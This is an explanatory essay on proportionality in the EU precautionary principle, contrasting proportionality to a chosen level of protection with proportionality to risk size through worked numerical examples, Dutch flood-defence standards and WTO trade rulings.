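# Proportionality in the precautionary principle: to the chosen level of protection or to the size of the risk

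## The Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious possible harm is no reason to put off measures against it. It began in environmental policy. The United Nations General Assembly first recognised it in the World Charter for Nature of 1982, and ministers from North Sea countries invoked it against dangerous substances in 1987. The governments that met at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 gave it its most quoted wording, that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states shall not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, wrote the principle into the environment title of its treaty in the same period without defining it.

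The EU's standard answer to how strict precautionary measures should be is in the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), a policy paper from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission wrote that measures should be "proportional to the chosen level of protection". This is a different rule from matching the severity of a measure to the size of the risk. Readers often confuse the two, but the same ban can satisfy one and fail the other.

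### Risk, and who decides how much is too much

A hazard is anything that can cause harm. Risk is the probability that accepting a hazard will harm something the law protects, and most officials also use the word to cover the severity of the harm. The General Court, the EU court that hears companies' challenges to Commission measures, drew this distinction in a 2018 judgment on insecticides and bees (available on BAILII, an online case-law archive).

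Regulators divide the work on a risk into assessment and management. Scientists do the risk assessment, which the European Commission broke into four steps. First, they identify the agent that may do harm. They then determine what harm it does and, if they can, at what dose. Next, they estimate who is exposed to it and how much. Finally, they combine these findings into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is, with the uncertainties stated. Politicians and the officials who answer to them do the risk management. They decide whether to act and what to do, which requires judging how much risk their society will accept. The Commission called that judgment "an eminently political responsibility".

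The judgment sets the chosen level of protection, which is how much protection against a hazard a political authority decides its people should have. The "acceptable level of risk" is the same choice, expressed as how much risk the authority will accept. In its 2018 judgment, the General Court described this choice as setting a threshold, defined by the probability and degree of harm, above which the authorities find it necessary to act despite the uncertainty.

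The Commission treated the precautionary principle as a matter for political decision-makers and distinguished it from the caution scientists use when they assess risk. Toxicologists, for example, use animal studies to predict effects in people, divide a tolerable dose by a safety factor, and set no acceptable daily intake for substances that cause cancer. Where data are poor, they may assume the worst case. The Commission conceded that combining worst-case assumptions exaggerates the real risk, but said it gives some assurance against underestimating it. Scientists take these steps before any political decision. The precautionary principle applies when these methods fail, for instance when scientists suspect a causal link but cannot show one.

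### Why the Commission wrote it

The Commission began work on the text before ministers asked for it. According to its *1998 Annual Report*, officials drafted guidelines in October 1998 at the request of Emma Bonino, then the Commissioner for consumer policy, and circulated them to consumer organisations and professional bodies. On 13 April 1999 the member states' consumer ministers, meeting as the Council, urged the Commission to be "even more determined to be guided by the precautionary principle" and to develop clear guidelines as a priority. They also unanimously welcomed the Commission's consumer policy plan that day, according to a minister's account in Hansard (1999), the record of the British Parliament.

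Food scares made the guidance urgent. The Environment Commissioner, Margot Wallström, presented the finished text to the European Parliament. She pointed to BSE ("mad cow disease") and to the poison dioxin, which had got into Belgian animal feed in 1999, and said that the Commission needed to explain how it would act coherently in such crises. *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, from the EU's research news service CORDIS, reports her remarks. In the Commission's press release that day, *Commission adopts Communication on Precautionary Principle* (2000), officials admitted that the public had lost confidence because authorities had taken decisions, or failed to take them, without full scientific evidence.

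The other pressure on the Commission was trade. A country can use an uncertain risk as a pretext for keeping out foreign beef or grain, and the EU was then in dispute over its ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. European Sources Online's *The European Commission unveiled its long-awaited policy paper on the precautionary principle* (2000) described the paper's aim as defending the principle against attacks from industry, the United States and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The Commission listed among its goals avoiding the use of precaution as "a disguised form of protectionism". By contrast, edie's *Europe accused of undemocratic revision of the precautionary principle* reported that the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of more than 130 environmental groups, feared that pressure from inside and outside the EU would erode the principle while officials redrafted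 it without consultation.

The drafting team came from both sides of the same divide. Agence Europe's *On Wednesday, Commission to present what it means by the precautionary principle* (2000) listed the departments involved as health and consumers, business, and the environment. The phrase "chosen level of protection" would have suited all of them. World trade rules let each member choose its own level, so the Commission could tell Washington that Europe was free to decide how high to set its level. It could also tell a European government that a measure stricter than its chosen level required looked like protectionism. Both messages appear in the text, and edie's headline, *EC defends precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*, reflected this double purpose.

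### Guidance, with some force behind it

The Communication is not law. The European Commission wrote that its guidelines are only general and "in no way" modify the treaty or the legislation made under it, and it did not present the paper as final. *Consumer, health and environment protection*, an entry in Parltrack's public log of EU procedures, lists it as a non-legislative document.

The Council nonetheless endorsed the Communication's "broad lines" in a resolution of December 2000, annexed to the European Council's *Presidency Conclusions* from the Nice summit, and called on the Commission to apply its own guidelines systematically. Parliament adopted a text in the same month and, according to Agence Europe's *EP calls on Council to adopt resolution on precautionary principal* (2000), wanted clear guidelines on enforcement. In the 2018 insecticide case, the General Court checked the Commission's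 conduct against the Communication's passage on costs and found that it complied. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the court annulled limits on another insecticide, fipronil, on the same day because the Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of not acting. The court treated that omission as a breach of the precautionary principle itself, so the duty to make the comparison can bind the Commission even though the Communication describes it as guidance.

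### The five general principles

Section 6.3 of the paper sets out five principles for any measure that an authority decides to take. They apply to all risk management, not only to precaution, and the Commission's point was that authorities must follow them even under uncertainty.

- Proportionality: measures should fit the chosen level of protection.
- Non-discrimination: authorities should treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they have objective grounds for doing otherwise.
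- Consistency: a measure should be comparable in nature and scope with those already in force in equivalent areas where the scientific data are complete.
- Examination of benefits and costs: authorities should compare what action and inaction would each cost the Community overall, in the short and the long term.
- Examination of scientific developments: authorities should monitor the science and revise the measure as knowledge grows.

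The sixth item in the Commission's summary covers who must produce the missing evidence. An authority may decide, case by case, to require it from the producer or importer.

### Proportionality, clause by clause

Proportionality was already an old idea in EU law when the Commission wrote its guidance. The General Court restated the principle in the judgment on BAILII: a measure must be suitable for its legitimate aim and must not go beyond what the aim requires. The authority must choose the least onerous of several suitable measures, and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. In section 6.3.1, the Commission adapted this principle to precaution by replacing the aim with a level of protection.

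The guidance first requires that measures "make it possible to achieve the appropriate level of protection", so a measure that is too weak is disproportionate, however cheap and popular it is. This part of proportionality is easy to overlook because people usually call a measure disproportionate only when it is too harsh.

The Commission then set two upper limits. Measures "must not be disproportionate to the desired level of protection", and they must not aim at zero risk, "something which rarely exists". The zero-risk clause limits the choice of level, since a measure aims at zero only if somebody has chosen zero as the target. The Commission did not say how near to zero an authority may go. Its wording was also not strictly consistent with the clause, because the same section refers to rapid action to "limit or eliminate" a risk.

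The Commission's passage on alternatives clarifies when a measure is disproportionate to the chosen level of protection. It says an authority should consider less restrictive measures that "achieve an equivalent level of protection", such as treating the product, reducing people's exposure to it, tightening controls, setting provisional limits, advising the groups most at risk, or switching to a safer product. A measure is therefore excessive if a milder one would protect people equally well, but a milder one that protects them less well is no objection. The Council put this more firmly ten months later, resolving that authorities should choose the "least trade-restrictive" of several means that reach the same level.

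The Commission observed that an incomplete risk assessment may leave managers with few options. An authority can rely on an exposure limit only if it has some idea of what exposure is safe. Without that, it cannot tell whether a limit would achieve the chosen level of protection, and can count only on blunter measures. A strict measure can therefore be proportionate when little is known about a risk, even if better knowledge later shows that a milder one would have been enough.

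The Commission wrote that a total ban may not be a proportional response to a potential risk in some cases, and that in others it may be the "sole possible response". Read with the passage on alternatives, these statements mean that a ban is proportional when no milder measure would achieve the chosen level of protection, and disproportionate otherwise.

At the end of the section, the Commission said that authorities should not limit their measures to immediate risks, for which proportionality is easier to judge. Some effects appear ten or twenty years after exposure, or in later generations, and the Commission singled out damage to ecosystems. The causes of such harms are the hardest to prove, so authorities often have to rely on precaution, and the risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure. The Commission therefore wanted authorities to consider long-term effects when judging whether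 rapid action is proportionate. It gave no discount rate for these effects and no rule for how much weight they should carry.

### One level, used three times

In the Communication, the chosen level of protection helps determine whether the precautionary principle applies, as well as how strict a measure should be. It first appears in section 6.2, on what triggers the principle, where the European Commission wrote that the scientific evaluation should show that the desired level of protection "could be jeopardised". Scientists need not prove cause and effect or quantify the probability, and managers should give due account even to a minority view if its holders are credible. But the evidence must bear on the chosen level, so a risk well within what society accepts does not justify precautionary measures, even if it is quite uncertain.

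Under section 6.3.1, the measure should be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. That level also helps determine how long the measure lasts. Under section 6.3.5, authorities should keep a measure for as long as the data remain inadequate and the risk remains "too high to be imposed on society". In the summary, the Commission added that "too high" is judged against the chosen level. The measure does not expire on a fixed date, but its justification ends if new findings show that the risk is within that level.

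Because the same level of protection governs when a measure starts, how strict it is and when it ends, a political decision to raise or lower that level can change all three without new science. In its resolution, included in the European Council's conclusions, the Council asked that measures take account of "developments in the level of protection sought". It also admitted that the appropriate level cannot always be determined in advance for every situation. This matters when the level is used to judge measures, because an authority that names its level only after choosing a measure can make almost any measure fit.

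### Two tests and a garden pond

Under the level test, a measure is proportionate if it achieves the chosen level of protection and no less restrictive measure would. Under the risk-size test, a measure is proportionate if its strictness or cost matches the estimated probability and severity of the harm.

Suppose a couple with a two-year-old move into a house with a garden pond. They first decide that she should not be able to reach the water by herself. Under the level test, they then look for measures that would achieve this. Telling her to keep away would not, but a fence with a latch would, and so would filling in the pond. The fence passes the test, and filling in the pond fails because the fence protects her equally well and lets them keep the pond. If the ground were too rocky for a fence and nothing else would keep her out, filling in the pond would pass.

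Under the risk-size test, the couple first ask how likely she is to fall in and how bad that would be, and then how much trouble and money the risk justifies. If they think she is hardly ever outside alone and hates getting wet, they may conclude that a fence is disproportionate and that a glance from the kitchen window is enough.

The two tests can also disagree in the opposite direction. If they had chosen a laxer level, such as never letting her out of sight for more than a few minutes, the fence would be excessive under the level test. But a neighbour whose own child had once fallen into that pond might rate the danger so high that, under the risk-size test, the fence would be the minimum required.

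### Where the text pulls against itself

Section 6.3.1 states the level test, but the other test, proportionality to the size of the risk, appears elsewhere in the European Commission's paper. Its sentences on bans refer to a proportional response "to a potential risk" and don't mention the level of protection. Someone who reads only the first of these sentences, quoted in a lobbying paper for instance, will naturally take it to mean that some risks are too small or too speculative to justify a ban.

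The passage on costs is harder to reconcile with proportionality to the chosen level of protection. In section 6.3.4 the Commission required a comparison of the most likely consequences of acting and of not acting, with an economic cost-benefit analysis where that is appropriate and possible. It added that the comparison must cover more than money, that protecting health carries greater weight than economic considerations, and that a society may be willing to pay more to protect something to which it gives priority. Yet it also wrote that measures must produce "an overall advantage as regards reducing risks to an acceptable level".

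That clause can be read mildly, to require that the measure do more good than harm in achieving the chosen level of protection. It can also be read strongly, so that a measure can fail because it costs too much, even if it achieves that level and no less onerous measure would. The Commission did not say whether the authority should then drop the measure, lower the level or accept the cost. The old EU formula for proportionality leaves the same question open in its last requirement, that the disadvantages not be disproportionate to the aim. Section 6.3.1 covers suitability and the least onerous means in some detail but barely addresses this balancing step, which reappears under the heading of costs.

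Consistency also brings in risk estimates. If a new measure must be comparable with those in areas where all the data exist, an official will look for a known risk that resembles the unknown one and copy its treatment. The level test would instead keep the level of protection constant across areas, and two hazards held to the same level may need quite different measures. The Commission asked for measures of comparable "nature and scope", which is closer to the idea that similar risks deserve similar strictness. The General Court, in the judgment on BAILII, found this passage to be worded in "very general, even vague terms".

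The shift from the chosen level of protection to the size of the risk began as soon as the paper was out. Wallström, one of the three Commissioners responsible for it, told Parliament that any action could be "proportional" to the scale of the problem, that is, to the size of the risk, as CORDIS reported. The EU's own short guide to the paper, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, also mixes the two tests. It lists proportionality between the measures and the chosen level of protection among its principles, but a few paragraphs earlier it describes authorities as deciding whether to act "depending on the level of risk", with several categories of measure available when the risk is high. The guide does not explain the difference between "level of risk" and "level of protection", which are easy to confuse on a quick reading.

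## Two tests of proportionality, worked through with numbers

The couple with the garden pond could apply either test without numbers. Governments usually have figures, though these may be rough, and can use them to turn both tests into rules that anyone can check.

Suppose an authority faces one hazard and has a list of possible measures, including doing nothing. For each measure, it needs to know the total burden, including money, lost trade and lost freedom, and the residual risk, the risk that remains once the measure is in force.

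- **Level test:** strike out every measure whose residual risk is above the chosen level, then take the cheapest of those left.
- **Risk-size test:** for each measure, multiply the harm it avoids by the value of avoiding that harm, subtract the cost, and take the measure with the largest remainder.

Let *c* be a measure's yearly cost, *p* the yearly probability of the disaster with the measure in force, *p₀* the yearly probability with no measure, *N* the number of people the disaster would kill, *v* the value of avoiding one death and *L* the chosen level. Under the level test, an authority chooses the measure with the lowest *c* among those with *p* ≤ *L*. Under the risk-size test, it chooses the measure with the highest *vN*(*p₀* − *p*) − *c*. The risk-size test uses *v* instead of *L*, so an authority can apply the level test without putting a value on avoiding a death.

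Economists call the first exercise cost-effectiveness analysis and the second cost-benefit analysis. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law and AI, uses this distinction to interpret the precautionary principle. The UN climate convention calls for cost-effective precautions, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given end, and the paper argues that this does not require cost-benefit analysis. The Rio wording on "cost-effective measures" can be read the same way.

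American law requires both tests for some expensive federal rules. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026), a guidance note for the US health department, quotes a summary of the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. The act covers federal rules that would make companies or lower tiers of government spend more than about $193 million in a year, at current prices. The agency must carry out a cost-benefit analysis. It must also choose the least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome option that achieves the rule's objectives, or explain why it has not.

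### Four measures against one disaster

Suppose a disaster would kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. On average it would kill ten people a year, although in nearly every year it would kill nobody. The authority values avoiding one death at $10 million, so the unmitigated risk is equivalent to losing $100 million a year. The authority can choose from four measures. A might be light inspection, B heavier inspection, and C a compulsory redesign of every plant. D is a ban, which leaves a small risk because some people will break it.

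| Measure | Cost a year | Residual probability a year | Expected deaths a year | Cost plus value of expected deaths | Cost per extra death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | $100 million | – |
| A | $5 million | 5 in 10,000 | 5 | $55 million | $1 million |
| B | $40 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | $50 million | $8.75 million |
| C | $300 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $301 million | $289 million |
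| D (ban) | $2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | $2 billion | $17.2 billion |

Under the risk-size test the authority should choose B. Its cost plus the value of the deaths it fails to prevent comes to $50 million a year, the lowest total in the table. The measure with the lowest total always has the largest net benefit, because every measure starts from the same $100 million loss. A's total is close to B's, but C's is much higher because C costs $260 million a year more than B and prevents less than one additional death.

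Some people apply a looser version of the risk-size test, which requires only that a measure's benefits exceed its costs. A and B pass this version, and C and D fail it.

Under the level test, the required measure depends on the level chosen. If the authority has chosen 1 in 100,000, A and B leave too much risk and C is cheaper than D, so it must take C. If it has chosen 1 in a million, C leaves ten times too much risk and only the ban is strict enough, although it is ten times safer than the level requires. If it has chosen 1 in 1,000, the unmitigated risk is already acceptable and the authority need not act, even though A would prevent five deaths a year for $1 million each. Both tests lead to B only if the level is from 1 in 10,000 to just under 5 in 10,000.

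The $10 million is realistic, and if anything low. American agencies use a "value of a statistical life", which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. According to U.S. Coast Guard guidance, if people will each pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them will together pay $13.2 million to avoid one expected death. The guidance adds that the figure is the value of reducing small risks, not of any particular person's life, and that economists should not use it as the only basis for calling a rule justified. For 2026, Kearsley gives a central estimate of $14.1 million and a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The current version of DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million, and its figure passed $10 million in the entry for 2017.

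The choice of value per death has a limited effect on the result here. At $6.6 million, the risk-size test gives A instead of B, because the last four lives B saves cost $8.75 million each. At $21.5 million it still gives B, and it gives C only above $289 million.

### The implied price of risk reduction

The last column of the table shows the price of risk reduction that a society accepts, knowingly or not, when it chooses a level. Moving from B to C costs an extra $260 million a year and lowers expected deaths from 1 to 0.1. Dividing 260 by 0.9 gives about $289 million per death avoided. Moving from C to D costs another $1.7 billion and avoids 0.099 of a death, or about $17 billion per death avoided.

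Under the risk-size test, an authority climbs this ladder until the next step costs more than the value the authority has stated. Under the level test, it climbs until it reaches the chosen level of protection, and divides cost by benefit only afterwards, if at all.

The cost per death avoided can depend heavily on which measure it is counted from. A defender of the ban could truthfully report $200 million, counting from no measure at all. That figure averages the cost over all ten deaths a year that the disaster would otherwise cause, though B would prevent nine of them for a fiftieth of the money. An opponent would count from C and report $17 billion. The opponent's figure is the relevant one if C is a real option, because the choice is then whether to go further than C. If C does not exist and the authority has to go from B straight to the ban, the relevant figure is about $2 billion.

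A high implied price shows how far a level of protection departs from the values the same government uses elsewhere, but it does not prove that the level is wrong. The authority may think 10,000 deaths in one day are worse than 10,000 scattered over centuries, or it may be protecting things the calculation omits.

For some catastrophes the gap is far wider. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses the fear that experiments at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, might end life on Earth. It accepts that on some forms of cost-benefit analysis a risk limit far below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year may be too strict, since the experiments advance basic science. Rough arithmetic supports this. With eight billion people alive and each death valued at $10 million, a yearly risk of 1 in 10¹⁵ amounts to an expected loss of $80 a year. Counting the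 people who would otherwise be born later could raise that figure by many orders of magnitude. The paper adds that a cost-benefit argument can show that a risk is worth taking, but not that it is negligible.

### When the estimates change

Both tests use risk estimates, although people often say that only one does. Suppose scientists find that the disaster is ten times likelier than experts had thought, and that each measure still removes the same share of the risk: 50% for A, 90% for B, 99% for C and 99.99% for D. Every probability in the table then rises tenfold. Repeating both tests with the probabilities multiplied by several different factors gives these choices.

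| Probabilities compared with the first estimate | Expected deaths a year with no measure | Risk-size choice | Choice at a level of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.1 | None | None |
| One tenth | 1 | None or A (a tie) | B |
| The same | 10 | B | C |
| 10 times | 100 | B | D |
| 100 times | 1,000 | C | D |

Both tests lead to stricter measures as the risk grows, but the level test does so sooner. At ten times the first estimate, C leaves a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is over the level, so the authority has to ban. The risk-size choice stays at B because the step to C now costs $29 million per death avoided, a tenth of the earlier cost but still more than $10 million. It changes to C once the risk is about 29 times the first estimate. It never changes to D, because even if the disaster were certain to happen every year, the ban would cost $17 million per death avoided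 beyond those avoided by C.

The level test therefore also uses risk estimates, but of the residual risk under each measure. The size of the unmitigated risk matters only if it changes those estimates or shows that no measure is needed. Suppose the extra danger came entirely from a fault that C removes, so that C still left a risk of 1 in 100,000. C would still pass, however large the unmitigated risk became.

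The reverse case is more awkward for officials. Suppose the estimate of unmitigated risk stays the same, but engineers find that C leaves a risk of 2 in 100,000 instead of 1. C now fails the test against the chosen level of protection, and the authority must spend another $1.7 billion a year on a ban. In the risk-size calculation, the same discovery adds $1 million to C's total and doesn't change the result. Under a chosen level of protection, small errors in an estimate matter a great deal when a measure is close to that level.

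Severity works differently from probability. If the disaster would kill 300,000 people instead of 10,000, the risk-size choice changes from B to C, and above about 17 million deaths it changes to D. A level of 1 in 100,000 stays the same whatever the death toll, unless somebody chooses a new one. An authority that wants severity to count has to consider it when setting the level. This is compatible with the General Court's description of the level as a threshold of both probability and degree of harm.

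### When the two tests agree

The tests give the same answer if the authority set its level by weighing costs against harm, and if protection can be added in small amounts with costs that change smoothly. Dutch dikes are the classic case. After the North Sea flood of February 1953 killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, the government's Delta Commission asked mathematicians how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig answered in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

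He had found no practical upper limit to the height of a flood, so no dike could be perfectly safe. But he could add the cost of raising the dikes to the expected cost of future floods and look for the height at which the total was lowest. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a chapter in a university textbook, works through a simple version with the commission's figures for South Holland.

The yearly probability that the sea tops a dike falls exponentially with the dike's height. On the Dutch coast each extra 76 centimetres or so cuts it to a tenth. A flood would destroy 24.2 billion guilders' worth of property. To convert a yearly expected loss into a single sum, van Dantzig divided it by an interest rate, reduced to allow for the growth of wealth; the textbook uses 1.5%. Raising the dikes costs 40.1 million guilders per metre, plus a fixed amount to start work. The best height is the one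 at which a very small further increase would save exactly as much as it costs, and at that height the flood probability is

*P* = *I* × *B* × *r* / *D*

where *I* is the cost per metre, *B* a constant (0.33 metres) for how quickly the probability falls with height, *r* the reduced interest rate and *D* the damage. The result is about 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000, and a dike 5.83 metres high.

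The formula does not contain the probability of flooding under the old dikes. If storms turned out to be ten times as frequent, the best flood probability would still be 1 in 125,000, and the Dutch would reach it by building the dikes 76 centimetres higher for about 30 million guilders. An authority could therefore adopt 1 in 125,000 as its chosen level, and the level test would then give the same results as a new cost-benefit analysis. The old flood probability would affect only whether the work was worth its fixed cost.

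This convenience requires that every tenfold reduction in risk cost about the same and that the damage stay constant. Damage does not stay constant in a growing economy. If it doubles, the best probability halves, and the authority must revise the level.

Even the Netherlands did not keep the level its commission had calculated. According to TU Delft, later political discussions settled on 1 in 10,000, which was the probability of the water level the dikes had to withstand. On the commission's figures, raising a dike that flooded with that probability by another centimetre would have saved about 12 guilders for each guilder spent. Engineers expected the dikes to hold somewhat beyond their design level, which would have brought the probability of flooding closer to the commission's level. But recent risk analysis found that dikes often give way before the water reaches the top, because the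 ground beneath or inside them fails. River dikes built to withstand a flood with a probability of 1 in 1,250 a year often have a failure probability nearer 1 in 100. The authorities had believed for decades that they met their chosen level. Since 2017, Dutch law has limited the probability of flooding itself.

Elsewhere in the country, the authorities set protection levels without weighing costs. According to Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*, the Delta Commission based other coastal areas' standards on how their potential damage compared with central Holland's. For the big rivers, a committee in 1993 considered only two options, 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250, because it was concerned about the environmental damage from dike works. Kind calculated efficient standards for each area and found that the rivers were under-protected, while many coastal standards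 looked relatively high. He also found no economic case for the general tenfold tightening that a second Delta committee recommended in 2008.

Fixed costs cause a different kind of disagreement. Much of the cost of a dike project is fixed, so it pays to raise the dike a lot and then leave it alone for decades. As the sea rises, the flood probability increases until the next project lowers it, so no single probability is efficient throughout. Kind adopted a proposal by Eijgenraam, who had built an earlier model of the dikes, to base the legal standard on a probability in the middle of the range. That works only if officials start planning when the flood probability reaches that figure and let it exceed the figure for a time. If they treated the figure as a strict limit, they would rebuild too early.

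The four measures in the invented example come in even larger steps, each leaving between a half and a hundredth of the risk left by the one before. Suppose the authority had found B best in a cost-benefit calculation and adopted B's residual probability, 1 in 10,000, as its chosen level. The two tests would then agree. If the risk later proved ten times greater, B would no longer meet that level and the authority would have to choose C, while a new cost-benefit calculation would still favour B. With a continuous range of measures between B and C, the authority could pay for just enough extra protection to meet the level, but here it has to pay for all the extra protection C provides.

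### Where each test breaks down

The level test has no built-in limit on cost because it only compares measures that reach the chosen level. At a level of 1 in a million, D is proportionate at $2 billion a year and would still be proportionate at $200 billion, because no cheaper measure reaches the level. At a level of 1 in 100 million, not even the ban qualifies, so the test gives no answer. Any limit on spending has to come from the choice of level or from a separate weighing of costs, such as the one the European Commission put under its own heading.

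It also places no value on safety gains beyond the chosen level, even cheap ones. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), addresses both weaknesses by combining the tests. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, refers to three regions of risk: one unacceptable, one broadly acceptable, and one between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The boundaries of the middle region serve as a chosen level, and costs count between them.

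British safety law favours safety over cost. A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, a standard that English courts laid down in 1949. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but its nuclear specialists start from rules of thumb. Under these, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones before they count as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of ten and $10 million per death, the authority in the example would pay up to $100 million for each further death avoided. On the first estimates, it would still choose B. If the disaster is ten times more likely, it would choose C, whereas the risk-size test gives B and a protection level of 1 in 100,000 gives D.

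The risk-size test fails when nobody can supply usable probabilities. An unknown probability has no neutral value to put in the calculation, and leaving it out has the same effect as entering zero. For example, a commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths it avoids by regulating fine particles and ozone, on the ground that the benefits were too uncertain to quantify. It had previously used about $11.7 million per life. It continued to count what the rules cost companies, so a measure meant to save lives now appears to have costs but no benefits. The uncertainty was real, but the agency could have expressed it better with a range of estimates than by omitting the value.

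Van Dantzig also had poorly known quantities, and for these he assumed the worst values that experts thought realistic. With all of them at their worst, the dikes had to be 6.73 metres high. He judged that combination too pessimistic and suggested that about 6 metres would be safe enough. Assuming the worst realistic values works when the experts' ranges are narrow. If the worst realistic probability is a thousand times the best, the answer depends mostly on which end of the range the analyst chose.

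Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add to the usual list of possible outcomes a catch-all for those that nobody has thought of. For the catch-all, the decision-maker knows only some limits on how good or bad each option could be. If those limits are wide and the catch-all carries enough weight, the sum of weighted benefits doesn't show which of two options is better. One alternative they examine is minimax regret, in which the decision-maker works out how much worse each option could turn out, at most, than the best choice made with full knowledge, then takes the option for which that amount is smallest.

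Suppose the authority knows only that the disaster's probability lies somewhere between the first estimate and 100 times that. If it chooses B and the true risk is at the top of the range, it is $640 million a year worse off than with C. If it chooses C and the true risk is at the bottom, it is $251 million a year worse off than with B. The ban could cost it almost $2 billion a year more than the best choice. The minimax-regret choice is therefore C, but only because the range extends so far. If the top were below about 57 times the first estimate, the choice would be B. The method uses a range instead of a single probability, but someone still has to justify the ends of that range.

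The level test can require less information, because the authority doesn't need an estimate of the unmitigated risk if it can set an upper bound on the risk that remains under some measure. A ban often makes this possible when no other measure does. In the example, D keeps the risk within 1 in 100,000 across the whole range of estimates, so an authority that has chosen that level could adopt D without determining where in the range the true risk lies. If the first estimate is right, C would also meet that level and would cost $1.7 billion a year less. The authority cannot know that until someone narrows the range, so under this test better science can save a great deal of money.

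## Who sets the level of protection, and what limits the choice

An authority cannot apply the level test until somebody has chosen a level of protection. The European Commission called that choice political, but said little about who could challenge it or on what grounds. Trade law has gone further. Under a treaty in force since 1995, each member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may choose how much protection it wants against unsafe food, pests and diseases, but may not restrict trade more than it needs to achieve that protection. Judges in disputes under the treaty had to decide what counts as a level, who may state it, and what to do when a government leaves it vague.

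### What the treaty leaves to governments

The WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, covers rules that protect people and animals ("sanitary") and plants ("phytosanitary"). According to the WTO's introduction, included in teaching materials from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), the agreement aims to let governments decide how much health protection to provide while stopping them from misusing that right.

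Annex A defines the appropriate level of protection as the one "deemed appropriate by the Member establishing" the measure. A note adds that many members call it the "acceptable level of risk". The definition contains no outside standard, so a level is appropriate if the government thinks it is. The limits come from other articles:

- Articles 2.2 and 5.1: a government must base its measure on science and on an assessment of the risk. If the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a provisional measure, provided the government seeks better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.
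- Article 5.4: when choosing its level, a government should take into account the aim of minimising harm to trade.
- Article 5.5: it must avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable differences between the levels it chooses in different situations, if these result in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.
- Article 5.6: its measure must not restrict trade more than its level requires, taking technical and economic feasibility into account.

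Article 5.4 is the only one of these under which a government should consider the cost of the level itself, and it is the weakest because it uses "should" where the others use "shall". Under Article 5.3, governments must consider economic factors, including the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives, but only when they assess a risk to animals or plants and choose a measure against it. No article requires a government to show that its level justifies its cost, so the treaty doesn't contain the risk-size test.

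It does contain most of the level test. Under a footnote to Article 5.6, a measure restricts trade too much only if there is another measure that

- is reasonably available, given technical and economic feasibility,
- achieves the government's chosen level, and
- is significantly less restrictive to trade.

The complaining country has to prove all three. The words "reasonably" and "significantly" favour the defending government, which need not adopt an alternative that is barely milder or hardly practicable. The footnote also does not require the contested measure itself to achieve the level of protection, so a ban that falls short of that level complies with Article 5.6 as long as no milder measure reaches it either.

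### How much risk a government has to show

The treaty's first big case was the United States and Canada's challenge to Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The 1998 ruling by the Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* established that a risk assessment need not show any minimum size of risk. It also held that "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that remains because scientists can never prove that something is perfectly safe, does not count as a risk. A government may therefore act against a tiny risk, but only one that scientists can ascertain. Europe lost because its studies dealt with hormones in general and did not assess the risk from residues in treated meat.

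If measures had to be proportionate to the size of the risk, governments could do less about smaller risks. The Appellate Body did not impose this requirement, so how strict a measure can lawfully be depends on the level of protection the government has chosen.

The chosen level of protection can also affect whether the scientific evidence is sufficient. In 2008, in the follow-up dispute US – Continued Suspension, the Appellate Body considered a European claim that the science on some of the hormones was still insufficient, which would allow a provisional ban. The panel had treated the chosen level as irrelevant to that question, and the Appellate Body disagreed. A government that wants more protection than international standards provide may need research that was not done for those standards, so studies that were sufficient for the standards may be insufficient for that government. A strict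 level does not make the evidence insufficient by itself, but it makes that more likely.

### The level comes before the measure

The WTO's Appellate Body separated the level of protection from the measure most fully in *Australia* (1998), its ruling on salmon. Since 1975 Australia had barred imports of uncooked salmon to protect its own fish from disease. A draft risk report in 1995 recommended letting in Canadian ocean-caught salmon under conditions, but the final report in 1996 recommended keeping the ban. Australia described its level of protection as "very conservative". It aimed to reduce risk to "very low levels", but said this was not a zero-risk approach.

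The panel had reasoned that a country's level of protection must be no higher than what its existing measure provides, and had compared the alternatives with that measure. The Appellate Body rejected this, holding that choosing the level is a "prerogative" of the government concerned and that no panel may replace a level the government has consistently stated with one the panel has deduced. The measure is a means of achieving the level, so the choice of level "logically precedes" the choice of measure. Inferring the level from the measure would assume that measures always achieve what governments want, which they clearly do not.

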